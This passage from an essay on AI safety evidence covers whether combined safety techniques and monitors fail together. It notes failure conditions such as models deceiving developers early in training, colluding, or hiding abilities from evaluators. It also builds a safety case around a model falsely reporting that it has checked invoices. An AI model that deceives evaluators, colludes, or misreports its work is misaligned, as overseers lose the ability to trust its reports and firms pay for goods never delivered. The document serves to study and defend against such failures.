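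Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these, but the developer of the fine-tuning method could easily be in this expert's position. If every earlier model made some false reports and the checkers find none from the new model in 10,000 tasks, either the method works very well or the checkers have stopped noticing false reports. Running another 10,000 tasks with the same checkers would not show which explanation is right, but mixing a few deliberately false reports in with the real ones might.

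### Whether safety techniques fail together

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who combines several safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but once in ten cases, the same rate as a single technique, if they always fail together.

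Dung and Mai considered seven techniques and seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, including any loss of performance.
- AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
- Models start to deceive their developers early in training.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely.
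- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models behave well in training but carry the lessons over to new situations in dangerous ways.

They judged that reinforcement learning from human feedback is vulnerable to all of these except the cost and collusion. Two related techniques, replacing the human evaluators with an AI system and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one, have the same five weaknesses and are also vulnerable to collusion. A developer who combines all three therefore gets much less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

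Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations to alter its behaviour, looked like a better pair. Dung and Mai thought the two clearly share only the last of the seven weaknesses. But they note that nobody has built debate into a leading general-purpose model, so this combination is still theoretical.

These are judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which people divide hard tasks among AI helpers and train a new model on the results. They mark it in their summary table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. The analysis is most useful as a list of questions to ask about any pair of safeguards.

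Developers can measure some of the overlap between two monitors' failures. Suppose they plant 100,000 false reports and each monitor misses 1,000. If the monitors fail independently, about 10 reports should get past both. If 500 get past both, the pair misses 50 times as many as developers would have predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. The experiment covers only the kinds of false report that developers thought to plant. To estimate the overlap for other kinds, they would need to know why each monitor misses the reports it does.

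### Mechanism and correlation in medicine

In 2007 the philosophers of medicine Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that, to establish that one thing causes another, medical researchers normally need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism that could produce it. A correlation may come from bias, or from a third factor that causes both things. A mechanism may be real but too weak to matter, or another mechanism may cancel it, as the CAST trial showed for heart drugs.

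The main objection to the Russo–Williamson thesis is that doctors have established causes without knowing a mechanism. In April 1847, 18.3 per cent of the women who gave birth in one Vienna maternity clinic died. In May a doctor there, Ignaz Semmelweis, told staff to wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and by June the death rate had fallen to 2.2 per cent. He thought that doctors were carrying particles from dead bodies to their patients, but he could not say how the particles caused fever, and most doctors rejected his conclusion. The thesis describes their reaction quite well, but as a rule for what they should have believed, it seems to excuse them for ignoring evidence that could have saved many lives.

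Defenders of the thesis reply that researchers need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A fall as large as the one in Vienna, soon after an intervention, is some evidence of a mechanism. This answers the objection but makes the thesis much less demanding. If a good trial can supply both kinds of evidence, a developer could satisfy the thesis with a randomised trial of the new method.

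Such a trial could show that the fine-tuning method reduces false reports on the tasks tried, but not whether the effect depends on the log. A developer who wants to sell the model to a customer without logs needs to know this, and it is one of the details that this weaker version of the thesis leaves out.

### What developers have to show

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate these models rigorously, meaning with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result does not come from a flaw in the method, and external validity if the result carries over to real use. Companies must also try to prevent a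 model from hiding its abilities or deceiving its evaluators.

Before release, companies have to justify in writing why the risks are acceptable, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This is close to a safety case with its doubts stated. The Code does not require companies to explain why a safety technique works, but they have an indirect reason to do so, because a company that knows what a result depends on can argue much more convincingly that the result carries over to real use.

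IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment such as the controllers that shut down a chemical plant, gives more weight to experience. Engineers can accept an existing component as "proven in use" if its operating history shows that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough. The history must cover one specific configuration of the component, under conditions of use that are the same as the new ones or close enough. If the conditions differ, the engineers must analyse whether the difference matters.

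Taken alone, the limit of 3 false reports in 10,000 tasks would place the fine-tuned model in the second-highest of the standard's four safety levels, which covers between one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands and one in 1,000. But the developer has 10,000 tests and no operating history, the model does many different jobs, and its configuration may soon change. A company that builds a product on another developer's model has even less control because, as Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update the model without notice.

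The proven-in-use route does not require engineers to explain why a component works, but it is hard to analyse whether a new condition matters without knowing something about what the component's performance depends on. The standard directly encourages the use of theory for software developed under it from the start, because it recommends formal methods more strongly at the higher safety levels.

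### Navaie's code for safety research

A safety case is only as good as the research behind it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code for that research. In plain words, its eight principles ask researchers to:

- register their plans in advance and release code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous material
- report all results, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest
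- claim no more than the evidence supports
- have an independent team try to break any major safety claim
- keep data and models in stable, documented versions
- make organised attack by critics a normal part of review
- maintain a register of what they do not know
- separate conjecture from fact, and say which decisions a claim can and cannot support

The code's requirements increase with the stakes. An early idea needs little more than a clear label as conjecture, but a claim used to justify deployment must meet all eight principles. The code is meant to let outsiders reconstruct and dispute the claim that a system is safe, not to certify that it is. None of the principles requires an explanation, and under the third, measured effects or formal proofs count as support.

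Navaie began a survey of AI alignment papers to find out how far current research falls short. None of the first ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, though nine discussed their limitations seriously.

With only ten papers in the sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share that cite independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent, so the true share could be more than one in four. One person coded all ten papers, whereas the full survey will cover at least 30, with two people coding each. A paper also cannot cite a replication done after it is published, so the survey may show that researchers publish before anyone has checked their work, rather than that nobody ever checks it.

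Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 to 2 for each principle, and reports that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers. But the accompanying table gives averages of 0.75, 1 and 1 for three of the four groups, and 0 only for the papers on testing models by attacking them. The finding on keeping a register of unknowns is clearer, because those scores are zero throughout. The developer of the fine-tuning method needs independent checking whatever other researchers do, so the case for it does not depend on these scores.

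### A safety case for the fine-tuning method

The developer could already write a safety case for a small trial. Suppose a firm wants the model to match 1,000 invoices a day with delivery records and report which invoices it has checked. If the model falsely reports that it has checked an invoice, the firm may pay for goods that never arrived. The firm limits each of these payments to £500, and a simple program compares every report with the model's log before the firm pays. The developer would claim that, during a 30-day trial, false reports will cost the firm no more than it can afford.

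The 10,000 clean reports are less useful here than they look because the developer has not shown that they represent the firm's work. If they do, the model will make at most about one false report every three days. Several other claims also lack support.

| What the developer needs to show | Evidence today | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks represent the firm's tasks | None | Results on a random sample of the firm's own invoices |
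| The checkers recognised false reports | None | The share of planted false reports that they catch |
| The model reports as honestly in real use as in tests | None | Results after researchers remove signs of a test |
| The method works again when someone repeats it | One trained model | Training and testing by another team |
| The method does not depend on something the firm lacks | None | The log and brevity experiments |
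| The program stops false reports before payment | The program's design | A proof or test of the program, and a count of incomplete logs |

The developer should therefore begin with the pessimistic assumption that the new model is no better than the old one and reports falsely on one task in 100. It would then make ten false reports a day. If the program misses one in 100 of these, about three will get through in 30 days, and the firm can expect to lose at most about £1,500. If the firm can afford that, the developer has a reasonable case for the trial without relying on the fine-tuning method. During the trial, staff would check a random sample of the reports, which would provide some of the missing evidence about the method.

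Even this modest case depends on the log. The program catches a false report only if the log is complete. The estimate that it misses one in 100 assumes that damaged logs are no more common among false reports than among true ones. If the model reports falsely mainly when its log is damaged, the program could miss nearly all ten false reports a day, and the firm could lose almost £150,000 in the trial. If the checkers also used the log to judge the 10,000 test reports, the same fault could have hidden false reports from them. Before the trial, the developer should compare a large sample of logs with the firm's own computer records.
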